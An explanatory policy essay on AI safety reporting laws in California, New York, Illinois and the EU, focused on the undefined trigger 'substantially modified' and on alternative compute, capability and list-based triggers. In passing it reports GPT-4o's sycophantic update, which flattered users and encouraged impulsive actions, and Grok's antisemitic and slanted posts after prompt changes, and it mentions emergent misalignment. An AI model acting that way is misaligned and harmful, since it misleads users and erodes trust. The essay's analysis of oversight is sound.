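# Enforcing Principle-Based AI Safety Reporting Duties Without a Precise Definition of a Safety-Relevant Change

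## What the reporting duties require and which terms they leave open

AI safety reporting duties legally require the companies that build the most capable AI models to give a regulator or the public certain information about the risks those models pose. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, created the first set of these duties in an American state and has applied since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that reuse most of its text, and the European Union's AI Act puts comparable duties on the makers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Each duty has a trigger, the event or condition that makes it apply, such as an accident, a date, or a change to a model or to the company's published safety plan. When the trigger is a change, legislators have mostly declined to specify how big it has to be.

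Suppose a developer releases a model with a full safety report. Four months later, it trains the model further on computer-security problems and replaces the old version with the new one. Its staff decide that the change is minor, so the company publishes nothing, but the retrained model is actually much more dangerous. On what grounds could anyone punish the company?

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains most of SB 53's publication duties, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". A state lawyer who sued over a retrained model would have to persuade a court that the phrase has a settled enough meaning and that it covers that model. The developer would answer that it had read the phrase differently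 and in good faith.

### From a trigger to a penalty

A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, whose content the legislature sets in advance. An order to drive with reasonable care is a principle. It states an aim, and police and courts decide case by case what that aim requires. (Legal theorists usually call a principle a "standard", which is easily confused with the technical standards that engineering bodies write.) Drivers know beforehand how fast the speed limit allows them to go, and police can check their speed with a radar gun, but the limit also permits 100 kilometres an hour in thick fog. The principle can prohibit driving that fast in fog, but people may then dispute what was reasonable.

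Legislators had a reasonable argument for regulating AI through principles. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argued that lawmakers should begin with compulsory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with how fast AI changes. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, described the California design as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to devise their own risk practices and government bodies get the power to verify what developers claim about them. This works less well when a developer decides that no report is due, because it has then made no claim to check.

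Enforcement takes five steps: the trigger occurs, the developer judges whether it has occurred, somebody outside the company detects the change, an authority assesses whether the developer judged correctly, and a court or regulator imposes a sanction. With a speed limit, the middle steps only require reading a number. With "substantially modified", they depend almost entirely on the developer's own judgement, and SB 53 leaves little for an outsider to inspect afterwards. A company that redacts part of a published document must keep the full text for five years, but the Act does not require a screening record, which is a written explanation of why a change did or did not need a report. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identified a similar gap in incident reporting: state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what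 evidence developers must keep.

Detection may then depend on an employee. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation they have "reasonable cause" to believe occurred. An engineer who thinks the retraining was substantial does not have to be right to be protected, but has no more of a definition to work from than the employer does.

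Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, and the penalty section covers only large frontier developers, meaning frontier developers whose group revenue exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to publish a basic transparency report but faces no civil penalty under the Act if it fails to do so.

### Change, event and care

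A safety law can leave open which changes a developer must report, which events it must report, and how much care is enough. People tend to call all three "vague" without distinguishing them, although each leads to a different dispute in court.

In the retraining example, the duty to report depends on whether the change is safety-relevant. Developers change their models all the time, and most changes don't affect the risk. If the statute doesn't specify when a change is significant enough to report, both sides can agree on every fact (how long the training ran, on what data, with what result) and still disagree about whether the company broke the law.

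Events are easier to define. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which all three state legislatures define by the same four categories of event. A dispute about an incident is therefore more likely to concern facts, such as whether somebody was injured and whether the model caused the injury. A court has a statutory definition to apply, though some of its wording still requires judgement.

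Care is the most elusive of the three terms in SB 53. The Act's opening findings include the remark that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but findings explain a law's purpose and do not impose duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* read the Act's catastrophic-risk test as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". The operative sections do not support that reading very well. They require developers to assess and write about catastrophic risk, but no section requires them to keep it below any level. A large developer has to write a frontier AI framework (its published account of how it manages catastrophic risk), follow that framework, file its reports and avoid materially misleading statements. A California court would therefore usually have to decide whether a developer did what its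 own framework committed it to, rather than whether it was careful enough in general. The framework's standard can be much lower than a general standard of care, or higher.

### Precise thresholds and undefined triggers in SB 53

SB 53 defines some of its terms precisely, with numerical thresholds for who and what the law covers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of three kinds: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

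Even these definitions contain vague terms. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The count of operations includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". That last phrase could matter to the retraining example. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are ordinary ways to train a finished model further, and the word "other" suggests that the drafters considered both material modifications, at least when counting operations. The state could therefore argue that retraining is never trivial. The company could reply that the reporting trigger uses a different phrase, "substantially modified", and that drafters usually change words to change the meaning, but neither argument looks decisive.

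The silent developer's size determines what it withheld. The basic transparency report gives a website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. These additions are the part the public would miss. The duty applies only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. If the company had kept the retrained model for its own engineers, it would not have owed a transparency report.

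A separate duty covers internal use. A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates. "Any" covers every assessment the developer has made, but this provision does not itself require the developer to make one. That obligation can come only from the developer's framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use.

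A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't define this phrase either, but outsiders can assess a change to the framework more easily than a change to a model. They can compare the old and new documents, whereas nobody outside the company can compare two sets of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

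Under California law, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The company could be penalised for the silent retraining on three grounds. It may have failed to publish a document required by the Act. It may have broken its own framework, which has to describe how the company decides that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. Or it may have made a materially false or misleading statement, for example by telling customers that its published assessment covered the new version. Only the ban on misleading statements has a good-faith exception, and the statement must also have been reasonable under the circumstances. The Act provides no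 equivalent defence for a company that honestly misjudged its duty to publish. Its honesty might at most reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at 1 million dollars per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the penalty.

### What New York and Illinois changed

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original bill in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. To address this, she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law into line with California's SB 53. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same numerical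 thresholds as SB 53. Like SB 53, it also uses the terms "substantially modified" and "material modification" without defining them.

New York's RAISE Act defines the start of the incident-reporting deadline more tightly than California's law does. California gives a developer 15 days to report after "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a developer that has not yet concluded that an event qualifies might say it has discovered nothing. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has, whichever comes first. The developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. The RAISE Act has no comparable wording for model changes.

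New York also gave the responsible office, a unit within its Department of Financial Services, general power to adopt rules under the Act and to consider additional reporting requirements. The office could use that power to explain what counts as a substantial modification. The rulemaking power that SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services instead covers which federal reporting regimes may substitute for the state's incident reports.

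The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeats the two undefined change triggers and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that starts from the same kind of reasonable belief. It mainly adds a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer complies with the framework and transparency duties. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

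New York and Illinois also require large developers to file an ownership statement and renew it after any "material change" to the information in it. "Material" is as vague as the adjectives above, but the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, so few people will need a court to decide what is material. Much of the difficulty with "substantially modified" therefore comes from the thing being modified rather than from the vague wording.

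The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the framework and audit duties. The Act applies the later date only to those duties, so the natural reading is that transparency and incident reports start in 2027, although the Davis Wright Tremaine summary could be read as delaying them too. Illinois developers will therefore have to publish a report for each substantially modified model a year before Illinois law requires them to explain how they identify one. In practice, the large companies will already have a California framework they can refer to.

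### The European Union's duties

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and secure those models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. Providers send these reports to the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya sets the deadline as "without undue delay", which is a principle rather than a fixed period.

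The Act does define a serious incident. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarised it as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition still leaves a good deal to judgement, since it gives no figure for how much property damage is serious.

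The Act also contains one duty that is close to a pure rule. Article 52, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or once it becomes clear that it will. The condition concerns high-impact capabilities, which Article 51 presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

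Article 55 contains no reporting duty triggered by changes to a model. That trigger is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that providers may rely on to show compliance until a harmonised technical standard exists. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code's safety chapter must send the AI Office a Model Report justifying the model's risks as acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company must also update the report as risks evolve and include "any material changes in the risk landscape". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories must repeat the underlying risk process before a "significant update" of an existing model. European officials investigating the silent retraining would therefore have to interpret "material"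 and "significant", much as Californian officials would have to interpret similar terms.

The Code is much more exact than the Act about incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

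The AI Office could not enforce any of these duties in their first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 for new models and will extend to older ones a year later (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Even 15 million euros is many times California's maximum for a single violation.

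### The duties side by side

The table lists the safety reporting duties under the four laws, along with the European Code's change trigger. As of early December 2026, California's duties are fully in force. The European duties are also in force, but enforcement is still limited to newer models. New York's duties and most of Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | Trigger words | Defined? | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
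|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: transparency report | "new frontier model" or "substantially modified version" | "Frontier model" yes; "substantially modified" no | Before or at deployment | Public, on the developer's website | $1m per violation, large developers only |
| SB 53: changed framework | "material modification" | No | 30 days | Public, on the developer's website | $1m per violation |
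| SB 53: incident | "critical safety incident" | Yes | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1m per violation, large developers only |
| SB 53: urgent incident | "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" | No | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | $1m per violation, large developers only |
| SB 53: internal use | "any assessment of catastrophic risk" | "Catastrophic risk" yes; "assessment" no | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | $1m per violation |
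| RAISE Act: transparency report and changed framework | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Public, on the developer's website | $1m, then $3m per later violation; large developers only |
| RAISE Act: incident | "critical safety incident" | Yes | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority if imminent | $1m, then $3m; large developers only |
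| RAISE Act: internal use | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1m, then $3m |
| SB 315: transparency report, and changed framework from 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Public, on the developer's website | $1m, then $3m; large developers only |
| SB 315: incident | "critical safety incident" | Yes | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; an appropriate authority if imminent | $1m, then $3m; large developers only |
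| SB 315: internal use | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Every three months, or a schedule the agency accepts | Emergency Management Agency | $1m, then $3m |
| EU AI Act: notification | High-impact capabilities | Partly; presumed above 10^25 operations | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: incident | "serious incident" | Yes, without figures | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
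| EU Code of Practice: updated Model Report | Evolving risks; a "significant update" in CSET's summary | Not in Article 55 | Ahead of the update | AI Office | None under the Code itself |

More states may pass similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counted bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, along with the three enacted laws, as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Congress could also suspend these state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would pre-empt state laws on AI-model development for three years. Its sponsors have not formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

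California has a procedure for updating some of its definitions, but it does not cover the terms that determine when a change triggers a duty. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The review does not include "substantially modified", even though that term is hard both to apply in advance and to verify from outside.

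## Why a safety-relevant change is hard to define in advance

SB 53 defines "frontier model" with a number, but legislators did not define "substantially modified" that way. A numerical definition would need a quantity that developers and inspectors can both measure and that rises with the risk. No known quantity reliably meets both conditions, because a developer can make a model more dangerous in many ways that have little in common.

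### What can change

In the silent retraining example, the developer changed the model's weights, but many other changes leave the weights alone. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), sorts changes to high-risk AI systems into four layers: the model, the system around it, its safeguards, and the organisation that oversees it. Most rows of the table below fit into those layers, but CERRE's list does not include computing power per answer, the breadth of internal use, or new evidence.

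| What changes | Example | How the risk can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on computer-security problems | The model gains a dangerous skill, or refuses fewer dangerous requests |
| Fine-tuning data | The same training method with data from a new source | The model's behaviour shifts, sometimes on subjects the data does not cover |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message) | One new sentence about tone | The change affects every conversation at once |
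| Tools and permissions | Permission to run code without human approval | The model can carry out what it could previously only describe |
| Computing power per answer | Hours of work on a problem instead of seconds | The same weights solve harder problems |
| Safeguards | A looser filter on biology questions | More users reach an ability the model already had |
| Internal use | Access for all engineers instead of one team | The model has more opportunities to cause harm, and outsiders see nothing |
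| Evidence | A researcher finds a way around the safeguards | The model is the same, but the developer had underestimated the risk |

A reporting duty triggered by modifications does not easily cover new evidence about an existing model. If a researcher finds a way around the safeguards of a model that customers have used for months, SB 53 does not require a new transparency report, because the developer has not modified the model or deployed a new one. This is true even if the published report is now badly out of date.

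A change to one system can also make another riskier. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The pattern of estimates now differs from the one the alarm system's makers tested it on, so the alarm system may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. The update probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification of either system.

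### Small changes with large effects

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but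 OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it proactively.

If a law had required OpenAI to report substantial changes, its managers could have decided in good faith that this one did not qualify. A court might have faulted their judgement and found that they should have listened to the expert testers. But it is difficult to think of a definition that would have made it obvious before release whether the change qualified.

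Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, misbehaved several times in 2025 after changes to its instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes the main incidents. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, after what xAI called an "unauthorized modification", Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. In July, it posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler.

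Even after the July incident, people disagreed about which instructions had caused it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a weekend update that told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI instead blamed a code update that had restored some outdated instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI's staff had to run experiments to find the lines responsible, one of which told Grok to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

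xAI also stressed that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. A developer could use the same point as a defence under SB 53, which requires a new report for a substantially modified version of a *model*. If only the instructions around the model have changed, the developer can argue that it is still the old version.

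After the May incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts, which would let outsiders compare versions but would not expose every change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that, in tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden control.

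None of these incidents came close to meeting SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. They are good evidence that a model's behaviour can shift a great deal after a change that looks minor, but they don't show that a sentence in a prompt can give a model the skill to help build a weapon. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also make it behave harmfully on unrelated ones, which researchers call "emergent misalignment".

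### A training-compute threshold

Training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, is the easiest of the candidate measures to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) already use it to determine when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of the modified model. The indicative threshold is met when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

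The Commission chose a fraction because training compute is roughly proportional to the model's parameter count (*N*) multiplied by the number of training examples (*D*). If the original training used *kND* compute, where *k* is a constant, then training the same model on *D′* new examples uses about *kND′*. The modification's share of the original compute is therefore about *D′/D*, whatever the model's size. In effect, the modifier becomes the provider if it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did.

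The one-third threshold is very high for a frontier model. SB 53 starts to apply at 10^26 operations, and one third of that is about 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the amount at which the EU presumes that an entire model has high-impact capabilities. The silent retraining would almost certainly fall below the threshold. The European Commission acknowledged in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, because most companies that fine-tune models escape the provider's obligations.

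The one-third threshold would not apply to the silent retraining in Europe, because the company retrained its own model. The Commission treats a provider's later development of its own model as part of the same model's life cycle, during which the provider must continuously assess systemic risk. Using the threshold in a law like SB 53 would therefore apply it to a purpose the Commission did not intend.

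A compute trigger misses every change that involves no training, including new tools, looser safeguards and the prompt changes behind the Grok incidents. It can also produce needless reports. In one of the Commission's examples, a model that can only play chess is not general-purpose, even though it was trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. A developer could avoid the trigger by splitting a long training run into several shorter ones, unless the law required them to be added together. The developer could also leave the weights unchanged and use more computing power for each answer.

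### A measured gain in capability

A law could instead require the developer to run the same dangerous-capability tests on the old and new versions, and to report if the score rises by more than a set amount. This rule is closer to what the public cares about, and it would probably catch the silent retraining if the tests covered computer security.

But capability is only part of the risk. As CSET explained, signatories of the EU Code of Practice must also consider a model's propensities, such as its tendency to hallucinate, and its affordances, such as how much human oversight it has. Grok's praise of Hitler reflected a change in propensity and required no new capability. GPT-4o's sycophancy was also a change in propensity, and OpenAI had not been testing for it.

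Tests of AI models are becoming harder to interpret. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"*, a commentary on the third draft of the EU Code, noted that developers could once give a model multiple-choice biology questions, see it fail, and conclude that it was safe. A pass is much less informative, because a model can know a lot about a subject without being able to help anyone do dangerous work. The commentary described a more realistic hypothetical test in which 100 copies of an AI system try to plan a small nuclear fusion device and order the parts. It is unclear whether the developer should pause training if six copies succeed, or if 60 do, but a legislature that wanted a capability trigger would have to pick a number.

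Random variation also makes small gains unreliable. Suppose a developer must report a rise of five percentage points on a 200-question test, and the model answers about half correctly. If the developer draws new questions each time, the difference between two runs of the *same* model has a standard error of √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200), or five percentage points. About one comparison in six would then trigger a report by chance. Reusing the same questions would reduce the noise but make it easier for the developer to train the model on the test.

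A developer that wants a low score can test the model without tools or give it little time. It can also release improvements gradually. If a five-point gain triggers a report, five updates that each add four points would not trigger one, although together they add 20. The law could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each version with the last one they reported on, rather than the previous one.

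### A list of change types

Legislators could also list the kinds of change that count. CERRE suggested indicative lists of changes that do and do not qualify, drawing on European guidance for medical-device software. An inspector would then only need to establish what the developer did, without measuring how it affected the risk.

Changes of the same type vary enormously in importance. Correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt and telling a chatbot to ignore certain sources are both prompt changes. In CERRE's example of recruitment software, an employer uses the vendor's settings screen to change how the software scores candidates and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The risk may have changed even though the code and training data have not. If a list of reportable changes includes settings, employers must report every small adjustment, but if it leaves them out, employers can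 transform the system without telling anyone.

Lists also go out of date. One written in 2023 would probably have omitted increases in computing power per answer, which became a standard way to improve performance only when developers began releasing "reasoning" models. Developers could also relabel a change, for example by describing further training as maintenance.

### The AI Act's definition of "substantial modification"

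The AI Act has a definition of this kind for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software and some medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. A system modified this way needs a new assessment.

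The definition compares the changed system with what the provider originally assessed, so even a one-line edit can qualify, and neither the amount of computing nor the type of change is decisive. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example that may affect compliance. It exempts systems that keep learning after release if the provider planned and assessed the resulting changes beforehand.

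Providers can therefore avoid the trigger by writing a broad first assessment, since an update that the assessment already covers is not a substantial modification. CERRE described the breadth of the assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. The provider is supposed to have assessed the updates it foresaw, so this isn't purely a loophole. But a provider whose assessment covers almost any future update is unlikely to have examined each one closely.

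The definition needs a starting point to compare a change with, but general-purpose AI has no single intended purpose or conformity assessment to serve as one. A company assistant, for example, may summarise CVs one day and write software the next. CERRE concluded that the framework does not transfer directly to such systems. A law could instead use the developer's own safety justification as the starting point, but the developer would then partly determine which changes it must report. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, so there is no enforcement record to learn from.

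### Five changes and three triggers

The following exercise compares two precise triggers with an open-ended one. Suppose a developer trained its current model with 10^26 operations.

- The compute trigger requires a report if a change uses more than a third of that amount, about 3.3 × 10^25 operations.
- The capability trigger requires one if the model's score on a fixed test of security and biology skills, taken without tools, rises by at least ten points.
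- The open-ended trigger covers any change that the developer should reasonably expect to raise catastrophic risk materially. The table assumes that an honest and competent developer applies it.

| Hypothetical change | Does the risk rise? | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Open-ended trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security training: 10^24 operations, score up 15 points | Yes | Missed | Report | Report |
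| Language training: 4 × 10^25 operations, score unchanged | No | Needless report | No report | No report |
| New permissions: the model may run code on outside servers without approval; no training | Yes | Missed | Missed | Report |
| Test practice: 10^23 operations, score up 12 points but no new skill | No | No report | Needless report | No report |
| Mixed update: 10^23 operations, many small adjustments, good test results; the model later proves much more willing to help attackers | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
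| **Total** | 3 of 5 | 3 missed, 1 needless | 2 missed, 1 needless | 1 missed, none needless |

These changes are chosen to show different ways a trigger can fail, so the totals don't indicate how often each failure would happen in practice.

The open-ended trigger does best only because of the assumption about who applies it. A developer that wanted to stay silent could argue that the security training mainly helps defenders and that it monitors the new permissions closely, and then report none of the three risky changes. A nervous developer might report all five changes, two of them needlessly. The same wording could therefore produce anywhere from zero to three missed reports. An inspector can check the compute column against training logs, but would have to redo the developer's risk assessment to check the open-ended column.

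The mixed update resembles the GPT-4o case. The careful developer misses it because nobody knows about the danger at release. Only a duty to report new evidence would cover it, and that duty would apply after the model had reached users.

### The case for imperfect proxies

The Commission called training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but adopted it because it wanted conditions that were simple to check. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, since they have to reserve the hardware. A trigger that catches fewer dangerous changes may still lead to more reports if developers know that an inspector can prove a violation.

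A numerical threshold also doesn't have to be final. When a model passes the AI Act's compute threshold, its provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A law on model changes could work the same way. Developers would have to report any change that passed the threshold unless they showed that the risk had not risen, and the regulator could demand a report on a smaller change.

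Legislators can also combine proxies. Suppose the developer in the exercise had to report any change that met the compute trigger, met the capability trigger, or appeared on a short list that included new permissions. It would report four of the five changes, two of them needlessly, and miss only the mixed update, which the careful developer also missed under the open-ended trigger. This result depends much less on the developer's good faith, although somebody would still have to check that it ran the tests properly. The third draft of the EU Code suggested a similar combination of milestones for reassessing a model during training, including a two- to four-fold increase in effective compute, the end of a training phase, and a set level of test performance.

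Whether two needless reports are too many depends on what a report involves. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. A one-page notice for each would have taken little effort, but a full risk assessment would have taken much more. Changes to prompts and filters are probably far more frequent, so even short notices could become a burden if the law required one for every change.

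Open-ended wording has disadvantages for developers too. Inference Magazine counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety section of the draft Code and argued that this gave the regulator too much power to decide later what the word meant. CERRE also favoured technical proxies or numerical thresholds where feasible, but accepted that regulators would still have to judge individual cases. Its paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

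The main weakness of a combined trigger is that developers who know exactly which tests and permissions count can look for ways to improve their models that avoid them. Legislators could keep an open-ended duty for such changes. A regulator would then still have to prove what "substantial" means, but in fewer cases.

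## How vague and precise duties change what companies do

A reporting trigger that combines compute, test scores and a list of permissions needs experts to design it, and the state has to pay them before the trigger catches any dangerous changes. The phrase "substantially modified" cost almost nothing to write, but each developer later has to pay to work out what it means for each update, and the state has to pay to repeat that work in any dispute.

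*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases its economic comparison of rules and principles on this difference in timing. It treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate matter. For example, a rule can be very crude, like a speed limit, while a principle can list many factors for the court to weigh.

### How many cases justify a rule

Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply to each case, while a principle costs *P* to write and *p* to apply to each case. After *n* cases, the rule has cost *R + nr* and the principle *P + np*, so the rule is cheaper once *n* exceeds *(R − P)/(p − r)*.

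Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $5 million to research, test and write, while a principle costs $500,000. Applying the rule to one update costs $10,000, mostly for running a set test, while applying the principle costs $100,000 in legal advice and expert argument. The rule costs $4.5 million more to create but saves $90,000 per update, so it becomes cheaper overall after 50 updates.

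Few companies develop frontier AI. If six large companies each release five important updates a year, about the pace OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, there would be 30 cases a year, and the rule would pay for itself after 50 cases, or 20 months. But if its tests go out of date after a year, the state would have to rewrite it before then. The first year would cost $5.3 million under the rule and $3.5 million under the principle.

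A rule is also less worthwhile when cases vary, because it will misjudge more of them. If the extra mistakes cost an average of $40,000 per case, the break-even point rises from 50 cases to 90, or three years' worth. But 12 companies instead of six would produce 60 cases a year, enough to justify writing a rule that lasted only one year if it made no extra mistakes. The argument for a principle therefore depends on the number of important updates and how long a rule stays useful, and nobody has good figures for either.

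The $5 million comes out of a public budget, while developers pay most of the cost of applying a principle, so a legislature that looks only at its own spending will choose principles too often. Kaplow also assumed that everyone knows what compliance costs, but a developer knows much better than the state how long a safety test would delay a release. Under a principle, the developer can exaggerate that delay to argue that its silence was reasonable.

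### Why uncertainty can produce too much or too little caution

A company that doesn't know what standard a court will apply might do more than the law requires, or might risk doing less. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed mathematically that a profit-maximising company could do either. Craswell and Calfee (1986) addressed the same question in a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

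In their model, *x* is the amount of risk a company takes, *L(x)* is the harm it can expect to cause, and *F(x)* is the chance that a court finds *x* too high. A company that loses in court pays for all the harm, so its expected payment is *F(x)L(x)*. At the level of risk that is best for society, *x\**, its net incentive to take slightly more risk is

[1 − *F(x\*)*] *L′(x\*)* − *F′(x\*)* *L(x\*)*.

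The first term is the part of the extra harm that the company expects not to pay for. The second is the increase in the chance that it will have to pay for all the harm. The company takes too much risk if the first term is larger and too little if the second is larger. Calfee and Craswell also showed that the two terms don't necessarily cancel out when courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

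SB 53's penalty is capped and doesn't rise with the harm, so it is closer to the paper's case of a fixed fine. Under a fixed fine, a company is deterred only by how much each increase in risk raises its chance of being fined.

Suppose every model change has a risk score from 0 to 100, and the legislature wants reports on changes that score above 50. The developer chooses its own cut-off and reports only changes that score above it. Each one-point increase in the cut-off saves the developer $15,000. A court is certain to review the cut-off and will fine the developer $1 million if it is higher than the one the court sets.

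| Where the court may draw the line | Most profitable cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At exactly 50 | 50 | The developer reports what the legislature wanted |
| Anywhere from 40 to 60, with equal probability | 40 | The developer reports too much |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100, with equal probability | 100 | The developer reports nothing |

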